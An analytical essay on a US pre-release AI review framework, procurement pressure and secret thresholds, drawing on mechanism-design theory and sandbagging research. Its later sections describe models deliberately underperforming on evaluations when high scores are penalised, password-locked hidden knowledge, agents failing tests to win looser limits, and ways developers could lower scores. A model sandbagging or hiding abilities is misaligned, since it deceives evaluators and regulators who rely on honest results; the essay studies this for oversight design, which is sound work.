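Whether a developer would rather be above or below the threshold depends on its business. Let *D* be the cost of giving the government access, including any delay, and let *V* be the value of the partners and customers that the label brings. A developer that takes part gains *V* − *D*. If it gets the label and refuses to take part, it loses *R*, the cost of refusing. It will choose the better option, so the label is worth

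the larger of *V* − *D* and −*R*

Suppose a month's delay costs Harrow $30 million, but hospitals and banks would pay it $40 million for early use of its model. The label is therefore worth $10 million to Harrow, which has a reason to score high. A rival that sells mainly to consumers would lose the same $30 million but earn only $5 million from partners. If refusing early access costs nothing, the rival can take the label, refuse and be no worse off. If refusing costs $50 million, it will give access at a loss of $25 million, so it would rather score low.

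The two developers face the same test and threshold, but one has a reason to exaggerate its model's hacking ability and the other to hide it. An official looking for manipulation would need to know how each company makes money.

For the label to be harmless, "voluntary" has to mean that *R* is zero, in which case a developer can never lose by being above the threshold. But as Tillipman notes, the order doesn't require the NSA director to wait for a developer's request before applying the label, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the choice by not making one.

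### Purchasing and the cost of refusing

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, argues that government purchasing can deter AI developers from refusing. The leading developers already supply the government and want more of its business. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute with Anthropic led officials to designate the company a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but by then other developers had seen how the government might respond if they defied it.

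Tillipman describes three ways in which purchasing could turn the voluntary process into a condition:

- Congress could write it into purchasing law. It did something similar when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and other buyers then began to ask for the same evidence.
- The executive branch could put it into purchasing rules. After a 2025 order against "woke AI", the Department of Energy made compliance with the resulting principles material to winning a contract and getting paid.
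- A single agency could ask for participation when it buys an AI system, with no new law or government-wide rule.

The condition could be a minimum requirement or a scoring advantage. Under a minimum requirement, a company that hasn't taken part can't win the contract. Under a scoring advantage, it can still bid, but taking part would raise its score. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and adds 5 points for participation. Harrow refuses to take part and scores 80, while a rival with a slightly worse bid scores 77 before the bonus and wins with 82. Once the other bidders notice and all take part, none has an advantage over the others, but Harrow still starts 5 points behind.

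Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because it changes behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. It can later become a minimum requirement. FedRAMP similarly began as guidance on cloud security, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and then became law. She sees the same pattern in the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification.

The pressure could also reach developers that don't sell to the government. A contractor that builds a federal service on Harrow's model may have to make promises about that model. It can face legal claims if those promises are false, so it will want matching promises from Harrow. Agencies also have a reason to ask for a central assessment, since most can't test a model's hacking ability on their own.

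Tillipman's account explains how officials could make developers take part, but taking part doesn't mean wanting a high score. She compares the covered label to a risk label and says it shouldn't be mistaken for a seal of approval. An agency buying a model to summarise letters has no reason to demand one that is good at hacking, and may only want to know that the NSA has looked at it. Purchasing therefore raises *R* without necessarily raising *V*.

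Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed an open version of this condition in May. According to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*, the group wanted developers to pass federal reviews to stay eligible for government contracts. The reviews would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons development. If a high score on those checks meant failing, contracts would reward low scores, the opposite of Harrow's contract to find security holes. The Americans for Responsible Innovation *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommended selecting developers for review rather than models, because a system's ability also depends on its scaffold and computing power.

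Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, so she had no example of an agency making participation a condition of a contract. Her precedents show that officials can turn voluntary schemes into requirements, but not how often they do. FedRAMP and the Pentagon scheme are well known partly because they became compulsory, so a fair estimate would also have to count schemes that stayed optional or disappeared.

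Developers may also have other reasons to take part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* agrees that participation may be nearly mandatory in practice, but attributes this to national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The export controls on Anthropic were a far more immediate threat than losing points in a future bid. Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to comply. Tillipman herself gives two reasons unrelated to purchasing: companies could help write the terms, and a voluntary system is a good argument against a compulsory one.

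It's hard to separate these explanations by looking at the largest developers, because they have federal contracts, reputations to protect and models that the government might restrict. A developer with a very capable model and no federal customers, direct or indirect, would be a better test. If it also took part, purchasing would be a less convincing explanation. For now, Tillipman's argument is a plausible forecast of how the framework could become more binding.

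### What has become public since August

Officials finished the framework around the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. The White House still had no plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that met officials to discuss it.

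Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who described them for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said that a covered model must be closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. During the government's 30 days, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to share versions close to the public release. Developers are then less likely to improve a model after the government tests it, as happened after AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, but they have less time to fix any problems.

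Because open models are excluded, a developer could avoid the label by releasing a model's weights, without changing its scores. Few developers would give away their best model to avoid a 30-day wait. But the exclusion means that open models get less scrutiny than equally capable closed ones, even though developers can't withdraw open models after release.

Protect Democracy sued for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, on several grounds, including national security and commercial confidentiality. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release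 Review Framework* (2026) found no court ruling on those grounds by early November.

The government did have to list the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny, one is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI developers naming trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release. Officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists they received, so early access seems to have gone to companies that were already customers of the developers involved.

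The earliest of these messages is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules. On 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to its partners and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, so some of the messages may concern those decisions.

### Whether secrecy favours large firms

More than two dozen organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could entrench the biggest developers' models. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity.

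*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) supports part of this complaint, reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. An invited company can plan its releases around the rules and object to terms it dislikes. Partner selection may also help established developers, because a newcomer with few customers has a short list to submit.

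Smaller developers, on the other hand, can release a product without waiting 30 days, because their models are less likely to reach the threshold and open models are exempt. The groups offer no evidence that any developer has lost sales because of the secrecy. It probably most disadvantages a company like Harrow that may soon build a covered model but hasn't seen the rules.

Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend. Tillipman accepts that developers would quickly game a public set, but objects to hiding the standard, the decision and any way to challenge it. The order gives developers no enforceable rights. The NSA both sets and applies the standard, and *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that independent research centres with security clearance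 assess the models and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

A secret threshold can also discourage manipulation. Suppose the label would cost Harrow $50 million, its honest score is 62, and lowering the score costs $1 million a point plus an expected penalty of $20 million. If Harrow knows the threshold is 60, it can lower its score to 59 for $23 million and save $27 million overall. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 70, it has a 60% chance of getting the label. Lowering its score to 50 would ensure that it avoids the label, but would cost $32 million and save only $30 million on average. Lowering it by less would lose even more on average.

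This protection weakens as a developer gains experience. If officials share its scores, a company with one model that got the label at 61 and another that didn't at 58 knows that the threshold is 59, 60 or 61. It could then spend $24 million to lower a new model's score from 62 to 58 and save the full $50 million. A newcomer with the same model would still have to guess the threshold. Large developers that have put several models through the process are therefore most able to game a threshold that the public can't see.

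## Why ability is easier to hide than to fake

A model can fail a hacking task it knows how to solve by stopping early or submitting the wrong flag. But if the test is secure, meaning that the tasks are new to the model and nobody helps it, a model that can't find the weakness can't pass, because the only way to get the flag is to break in. Harrow can therefore lower an honest score of 62 to 58 far more easily than it can raise an honest 58 to 62.

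Economists studied this asymmetry before anyone tested AI models for hacking. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) gives the example of a technology firm whose hiring committee cares too much about social skills. The firm can ask the committee to support its claims about candidates' programming skills with certificates. The committee can hide a certificate to make a strong programmer look weak, but it can't produce one that a weak programmer never earned. Certificates are *one-sided evidence*, which the holder can withhold but not fabricate.

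Success on a secure test is also more conclusive than failure. Capturing the flag in a hacking challenge proves that the model is able to do it, but a failure may be due to inability, weak elicitation or sandbagging.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers study a firm that chooses between two projects on the word of an adviser with its own favourite. If the adviser can say anything, and its preferences are unrelated to profit, the firm might as well pick at random. If the adviser can understate a project's profit but not overstate it, the firm's best rule is to make one project always available and let the adviser choose the other only if it shows that the project's profit meets a cutoff. The adviser wants more options, and understating profit can't give it any, so it has no reason to do so.

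### What a model can pass for

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, provided the general theory. In their model, what an agent can report to a rule-maker depends on what is true of the agent. For an AI test, let *a* be the number of tasks out of 100 that a model solves at full effort, and let *M*(*a*) be the set of scores it can get. Leaving luck aside, a secure test gives

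*M*(*a*) = every score from 0 to *a*

Now let *r*(*s*) be what the developer gains or loses after a score of *s*. If underperforming is free, the developer picks the best score within reach and receives

the largest *r*(*s*) among the scores in *M*(*a*)

A stronger model can get every score that a weaker one can, plus some higher ones. So if the consequences depend only on the score, no rule can leave the developer of a stronger model worse off than the developer of a weaker one. This is a problem for restriction thresholds, which are meant to do exactly that.

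If a $50 million contract requires a score of at least 70, a model with an ability of 80 wins it, but a model with an ability of 40 can't score high enough. The threshold therefore separates the two models, and neither developer gains by distorting its score.

If reaching 70 instead triggers a delay that costs $50 million, the developer of the strong model makes it score 69, and neither model is delayed. A regulator who suspects this might lower the threshold to 50, but then the strong model can score 49. It can also score exactly 40, the same as the weak model.

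A regulator in this position has to treat both models alike. Suppose the strong model would do an average of $200 million of harm without a delay, the weak one would do none, and delaying a model costs $50 million but prevents any harm. If 10% of models are strong, delaying none costs an average of $20 million per model and delaying all of them costs $50 million, so the regulator should delay none. If 40% are strong, delaying none costs $80 million per model, so the regulator should delay all of them, including the 60% that are harmless. A regulator that knew each model's ability would delay only the strong ones, at an average cost of $5 million per model in the first case and $20 million in the second.

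### A limit on how much a developer can hide

Green and Laffont mainly studied the *revelation principle*, which economists use to simplify problems like this. It holds that whatever a rule-maker can achieve with some rule, it can also achieve with a rule under which everyone reports truthfully. Green and Laffont identified the condition under which the principle still holds when agents can tell only some lies. The condition is that if one agent can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, the first can also pass for the third. A secure test on which any model can underperform by any amount meets this condition.

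The condition fails if a developer can hide only a limited amount of ability. Suppose the regulator would notice a drop of more than 30 points, and three models have abilities of 20, 50 and 80. The 80 model can pass for the 50 model, and the 50 model for the 20 model, but the 80 model can't pass for the 20 model. A regulator that wants to restrict only the strongest model can then restrict every model that scores 50 or more. The strongest model can't score below 50 without being noticed, while the middle model can score 49 and avoid the restriction.

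This rule treats all three models correctly even though one of them sandbags, which no rule that kept everyone honest could do. In *Implementation with partial verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive, and they study rules that don't rely on truthful reports. For AI, it is difficult to know how much ability developers can hide. If they can actually hide 40 points, this rule misses the model it was meant to catch.

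### When more capable AI agents are better aligned

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents whose abilities and aims are unknown. It defines a *verification order*, in which one agent ranks at or above another if it can pass every test that the other can. The higher-ranked agent can therefore pose as the lower-ranked one.

Their sandbagging example is abstract, but they suggest spending limits as one use. Suppose an AI agent buys computing time for a company. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and only the agent knows it. The agent wants to overspend by a fixed amount, its *bias*. Its capability is the largest purchase it can carry out. The company tests the agent's capability and sets a spending limit based on the result.

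If the bias is $200,000, the best limit is $800,000. That limit stops the agent whenever the right amount is above $600,000, and in those cases the right amount averages $800,000. The average is the best choice because the company's loss is the square of the error. In general, the best limit is $1 million minus the bias, or the agent's capability if that is lower.

Suppose a weaker agent can spend up to $800,000 and a stronger one up to $1 million. If the weaker agent's bias is $300,000 and the stronger one's is $100,000, the best limits are $700,000 and $900,000. The weaker agent would like the higher limit but can't pass the stronger agent's test, and the stronger agent has no reason to fail it. The company does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

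If the two agents swap biases, the best limits become $800,000 for the weaker agent and $700,000 for the stronger one. The stronger agent now fails the test on purpose to get the higher limit. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, the company's best option is a single limit of about $776,000, which it could have set without running the test.

Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias never rises with capability, the designer does as well as with full knowledge, but if bias never falls, testing reveals nothing useful and a single set of permissions works as well as any more complex scheme. If agents of middling capability are the most biased, those agents share one limit, while the most capable get more freedom because they can prove that they are above that range.

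The designer in this example doesn't know the agent's capability but knows how bias varies with it. Nobody knows this about real AI systems. Whether more capable systems will be better or worse aligned is one of the main disagreements in AI safety, and the value of the test depends on the answer.

### If the developer is the one hiding

The agent in that example is the AI itself. When the agent is instead the developer, bias means the gap between how freely it wants to release a model and how freely the public would want it to. More capable models tend to earn more, so the developer usually loses more by holding one back. If they are also more dangerous, the gap widens with capability, which is the case where testing reveals nothing useful. A company with a very capable model may also have more to lose from a disaster, but that would have to outweigh the lost sales to stop the gap from widening.

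An AI that sandbags strategically has to work out that it is being tested and what will follow, whereas a developer can read the rules. Bergemann and colleagues add that training can favour models that hide misbehaviour even if the models understand nothing about their situation. A company that drops whichever testing methods cause delays could similarly end up misleading a regulator without anyone intending to.

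Developers also have more ways to change a score than an AI acting alone. They can submit an older checkpoint, cut the token budget or train the model on the answers. The last matters most to the theory that ability is easier to hide than to fake, because it raises the score. A weak AI can't fabricate a solution to an unfamiliar task on its own, but a developer with a copy of the test may be able to supply one.

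On the other hand, a company leaves records, and its employees can disclose what they know. A regulator can also use fines or payments to offset some of the harm a high score does to a company.

The AI may even be deceiving its own developer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to catch them. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored full performance, so a model can't always keep its ability hidden. But a developer that wants a low score won't run that training, and outsiders can run it only if they have the necessary access.

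### Scores that exceed ability

The contract test distinguishes the two models only because the weak one can't reach 70. If its developer obtains the answers to 35 of the 60 tasks the model can't solve, the weak model scores 75 and wins a contract too.

Raising the threshold to 76 would separate them again, but the buyer would need to know the size of the leak, and models that score from 70 to 75 without cheating would fail. If the leak covers 40 tasks, the weak model reaches 80 and no threshold can separate the two. A developer facing a restriction has no use for the leaked answers. An accidental leak, such as test questions in the training data, may even hurt the developer by making its model look more dangerous than it is.

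Luck can also raise a model's score above its ability, as in Harrow's repeated runs, but it mainly helps models already close to the threshold. A model with a 40% chance of solving each task has about a one-in-a-billion chance of solving 70 out of 100.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2019) capture this uncertainty by letting an agent's true type set its probability of passing each test. The rule-maker hears the agent's claim about its type before choosing which test to give. They work out when each type has a test that is best at screening out all the others. In AI evaluations, if a developer says its model can handle day-long jobs, the evaluator should test it on day-long tasks, since a weaker model might do just as well on a hundred short ones.

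### How well people fake good and bad

The theory also assumes that underperforming takes no effort. Psychological research on how well people can distort their own test results offers a rough comparison. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* defines *faking good* as trying to appear better than one is, as job applicants may do, and *faking bad* as trying to appear worse, as some patients do to get a diagnosis.

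Much of this work uses personality questionnaires. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* (Kyllonen and Kell, 2018) summarises Viswesvaran and Ones's 1999 meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers told people to fake. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* covers 33 studies that compared real job applicants with non-applicants. In *The Fakability of Bar-On's Emotional Quotient Inventory Short Form*, 229 students rated their own emotional intelligence, once honestly and once while faking good.

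Ability tests are closer to AI evaluations. PsyPost's *Trying harder on an intelligence test does not actually improve your score* (2026) describes an experiment by Bates in which a financial reward made people more willing to work hard on a spatial reasoning test. In other studies, healthy people faked impairment. *Computerized Analysis of Verbal Fluency* reports results from a word-listing task, and *A Computerized Test of Design Fluency* reports an experiment by Demakis in which undergraduates drew patterns. *The Dyad-Adaptive Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test (DA-PASAT)* describes a study that tested each participant on mental addition both at full effort and while faking.

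The table gives the results in standard deviations. A rise of half a standard deviation takes an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and a fall of one and a half takes them to about the 7th.

| Test | Direction | Size of the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire, instructed faking | Up | 0.48 to 0.65 | Kyllonen and Kell |
| Personality questionnaire, instructed faking | Down | Two to three times as large | Kyllonen and Kell |
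| Personality questionnaire, real applicants | Up | 0.11 to 0.45 | *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* |
| Self-rated emotional intelligence | Up | 0.83 | *The Fakability of Bar-On's Emotional Quotient Inventory Short Form* |
| Spatial reasoning, with a financial reward | Up | About zero | PsyPost |
| Listing words | Down | About 1 | *Computerized Analysis of Verbal Fluency* |
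| Drawing patterns | Down | 1.63 | *A Computerized Test of Design Fluency* |
| Mental addition | Down | 1.39 | *The Dyad-Adaptive Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test (DA-PASAT)* |

People can fake a questionnaire in both directions, since a lazy person can agree with "I work hard". They still lower their scores more than they raise them, perhaps because most people already describe themselves favourably. On ability tests, scores drop a lot when people fake low, while the reward for trying harder barely raised them. This is what we would expect if test scores are one-sided evidence of ability, although the rows come from different people and experimental designs.

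O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, write that ability-based tests "cannot be faked", since test-takers should be trying to score as high as they can. That assumption is reasonable for job applicants, but not for a developer that faces a delay for scoring 70. Kyllonen and Kell write that people often don't try hard on tests with no consequences for them, so a score can fall short of ability without deception.

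### What it costs to underperform

It is easy to score badly but seems harder to do it convincingly. Only 42% of the people who faked on the addition test scored low enough to fall in the abnormal range. The people faking ADHD in *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* instead overdid it, scoring worse than real patients in most areas. The study suggests that five or more extremely low results could help clinicians spot a faker.

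Unlike these volunteers, a developer can run a similar test in private as often as it likes and train the model until it reliably scores 69. The model's failures would also need to follow a believable pattern, since a model that solves the hardest tasks and misses easy ones would look odd.

Underperformance can also cost the developer sales if customers see the low score. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) gives a theoretical model of this kind of trade-off, in which a perfectly rational agent sandbags, giving up some performance to survive an evaluation.

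The developer may also have to keep the ability hidden after release. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends Bergemann and colleagues' approach to ongoing relationships. Tian distinguishes *verification*, which limits what an agent can claim, from *monitoring*, which produces evidence about what the agent is like and what it does. If a model scores 69 on the test and then solves much harder problems for customers, monitoring can reveal the difference, and the regulator can tighten the model's permissions. Monitoring works best for skills that customers pay for. It may miss a skill such as breaking into networks, which ordinary users might not ask a chatbot to do for years.

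### Abilities the developer hasn't found

Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent knows its own capability, although they write that AI capabilities "are discovered rather than specified ex-ante". The developer has to discover them too. Suppose Harrow has a model with a true ability of 80, but its tests so far have shown only 60. Harrow could spend $5 million on a better scaffold, which would have a 50% chance of bringing out the other 20 points.

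If a score of 70 wins the $50 million contract, the $5 million scaffold is worth $25 million on average, so Harrow builds it. If a score of 70 triggers the $50 million delay, Harrow would spend $5 million and risk a score it would then have to report or conceal. It can instead skip the scaffold and report 60 in good faith.

Harrow hasn't lied, so a penalty for lying wouldn't apply, although a rule requiring thorough elicitation might. Commercial pressure also encourages thorough testing in some areas, because Harrow needs to know how well its model writes code to sell it. It has much less commercial reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

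### More than one kind of ability

A single score can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Suppose one model scores 80 on attacking websites and 40 on reverse engineering, and another scores 40 and 80. Both average 60, but neither can pass for the other, because each would need a skill it lacks. Either can pass for a model that scores 40 on both.

Separate thresholds tell a buyer more than an average does. A contract that requires 70 on website attacks goes to a model that can do the work, while one that requires an average of 60 could also go to a model that can't. But a developer can still avoid a restriction that starts at 70 on website attacks, because the capable model can drop to 69 on that test and keep its other score. Bergemann and colleagues point to evidence that models can underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on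 general benchmarks. A developer could therefore avoid a restriction without making its product look worse to most customers.

Bergemann and colleagues reduce their sandbagging example to one dimension by assuming that an agent's capability determines its bias. Without that assumption, two agents could be equally capable with only one of them badly biased. Both can pass the same capability tests, so the designer can't tell them apart from their scores, even if neither is hiding anything.

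## Sandbagging under thresholds that restrict

A developer can end up below a restriction threshold in at least four ways, only one of which makes its model much less dangerous. Suppose again that a score of 60 or more on the hacking test delays a release, and that Harrow's model would score 62 if tested honestly.

| Response | What Harrow does | Can the model still hack? | What would reveal it |
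|---|---|---|---|
| Underperformance in the test | Trains the model to fail tasks it can do | Yes | Retraining the model, or an employee's account |
| Weak elicitation | Uses a small token budget and a poor scaffold | Yes | A repeat test with more effort |
| Staying under a proxy | Keeps training just short of a limit on computing power | Possibly | A direct test of hacking |
| Removing the ability | Leaves material on computer attacks out of the training data | Much less | The skill doesn't come back after brief retraining |

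Regulators can set a threshold on a *proxy*, something easier to measure than danger. Staying under the threshold is usually legal, but regulators want developers to remove the dangerous ability or accept the restriction.

### Models that do worse when high scores are penalised

The first experiments tested whether models could underperform selectively. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models at the time, to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on those questions fell while their general scores held up. The team also trained smaller models to hide such knowledge from anyone without a password, and the models also hid it on questions outside the training set. Models could also aim for a particular score, which a developer would need in order to land just below a threshold.

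These models were told to underperform, so the results show what a developer could arrange. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether a model would underperform without being told to. They gave models the same multiplication test under two conditions. In one, the model came across documents indicating that its developers would remove the skill if it scored high. In the other, a low score would count against it.

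Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the answers right when low scores were penalised, but only 34% when high scores were penalised. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%, and Claude 3 Opus from 35% to 20%. Other models showed no clear difference. The researchers usually gave the models a goal that a high score would put at risk, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even without such a goal.

Since only the consequence changed, the drop is good evidence that the direction of the incentive can affect a model's score. But the models had just read text that spelled out the stakes, the test covered a harmless subject, and much stronger models have since replaced all the models tested.

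In a newer design, described in *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers give a model a harmless test, tell it that the test is a proxy for a test of dangerous capabilities, and train it on invented documents that support this claim. They also tell the model that it has already answered 10 questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The test includes only questions that the model answered correctly under ordinary conditions.

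A drop in the model's score in this experiment would be hard to interpret. The instructions explicitly tell the model to underperform covertly, so part of any drop would be due to obedience. Choosing questions the model answered correctly the first time would also cause some decline, because a model that guessed correctly once may guess wrong the next time.

### What auditors can detect

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI formed two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The other had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, rewording prompts and measuring activity inside the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Calling every model honest would have been correct for three of the five.

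The first team had trained odd habits into the honest models, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still got only two of the five right.

Training on the single correct demonstration that restored the sandbaggers' performance also raised the scores of some honest models. Suppose that 10 of 100 models sandbag, and that this training raises the scores of all 10 and of 30% of the honest ones. A regulator that treated improvement as proof of sandbagging would then be wrong in 27 of 37 cases, or almost three-quarters of the time.

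A regulator could avoid accusing anyone by training every model this way and using the resulting score. However, the demonstration has to come from the same kind of task as the test, since demonstrations from other tasks didn't work. A worked example of a 20-hour network attack is much harder to produce than a worked answer to a chemistry question.

The experiment was also small, with sandbaggers that all came from one base model, and its tests had clear right answers. The first team trained the underperformance in directly, so the results are a better guide to catching a dishonest developer than to catching a model that decides to hide its ability. The researchers add that sandbagging by such a model might be harder to undo.

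Another approach looks for patterns in the wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model, chose options E and F for 58% of its answers when told to sandbag on a multiple-choice test. Shuffling the options shows whether a model favours certain letters or avoids certain answers. This would easily expose a clumsy sandbagger, but the paper warns that a more sophisticated one could imitate a normal spread of answers.

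In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, looked for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5 by using an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. A checklist is more useful when the model may be fooling its developer than when the developer may be fooling METR, although a developer that gives a false answer in writing has more to lose if it is discovered.

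### Hidden or removed

Retraining can also help show whether a developer has removed an ability or merely hidden it. If training on one worked example raises a model's score from 40 to 80, the model probably had most of the skill already.

An honest developer can wrongly report that it has removed a dangerous ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that shallow attempts to make a model forget something may lower its test scores without removing the ability.

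Leaving the material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so web search might bypass the filter.

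This would probably be harder for hacking. Finding a security hole takes much of the same knowledge as fixing one, and customers pay for models that write and repair software. Harrow could lose sales by removing the ability, whereas having the model underperform on the test would leave the product unchanged.

### Whether developers have done it

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI developer deliberately lowering a capability score to avoid a restriction. Confirming one would take something like an internal record of a higher score, an employee's testimony, or an outside test of the same model version that found far more ability. Developers control most of that evidence, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

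The best-documented dispute over a low estimate concerns how much Anthropic says AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, sets a threshold for this speedup. One way to reach it is for the pace of progress to double, with AI plausibly causing a substantial part of the increase.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up below a factor of 2. METR read both this public report and the private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes how they differed in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative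 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

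A figure of 1.97 is on the side of the threshold that suits Anthropic, but nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the company's more recent progress. Most of the evaluators thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

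The evidence was uncertain enough that an honest analyst could have written either "less than two" or "about two". METR has a good case that the public report understated the acceleration, since it left out doubts that Anthropic had expressed privately. The reason is unclear, because a company that believed its estimate was too high could have published the same sentence as one that wanted to avoid the threshold. Outsiders can't check much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep other developers from speeding up too.

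METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had raised a different problem with Anthropic's February report. It accepted the report's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It questioned the report's use of survey answers and said the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. When a threshold depends on a written argument, that argument can have weaknesses like these even if every test score is accurate.

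Anthropic also sets the threshold. Three new versions of its policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the August report lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes. A developer that sets its own threshold can revise it, which Harrow can't do when a regulator sets it. Such revisions aren't evidence of evasion, since they can make a threshold stricter as well as looser.

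### Developers that declared a threshold crossed

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. Its policy covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, so it didn't have to wait for benchmark results, which come out well after the research that produced them. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

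To stay under the threshold, Anthropic could have kept disputing the evidence, but by then denial had become riskier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The statement also appeared in a filing for a planned sale of shares. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of such a document, so a low estimate that helps the company under its safety policy can create legal risk in a prospectus.

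Anthropic also chose the policy's consequences. It plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and do more security research. It also makes tougher recommendations for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic took a much more costly step on 30 November, when it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The timing doesn't prove that the threshold caused the pause, but a company interested only in avoiding restrictions wouldn't have imposed this one on itself.

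OpenAI's "Critical" rating is closer to Harrow's case because it concerns hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, and that it had expanded the testing of its safeguards. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it was the company's first model to reach that level.

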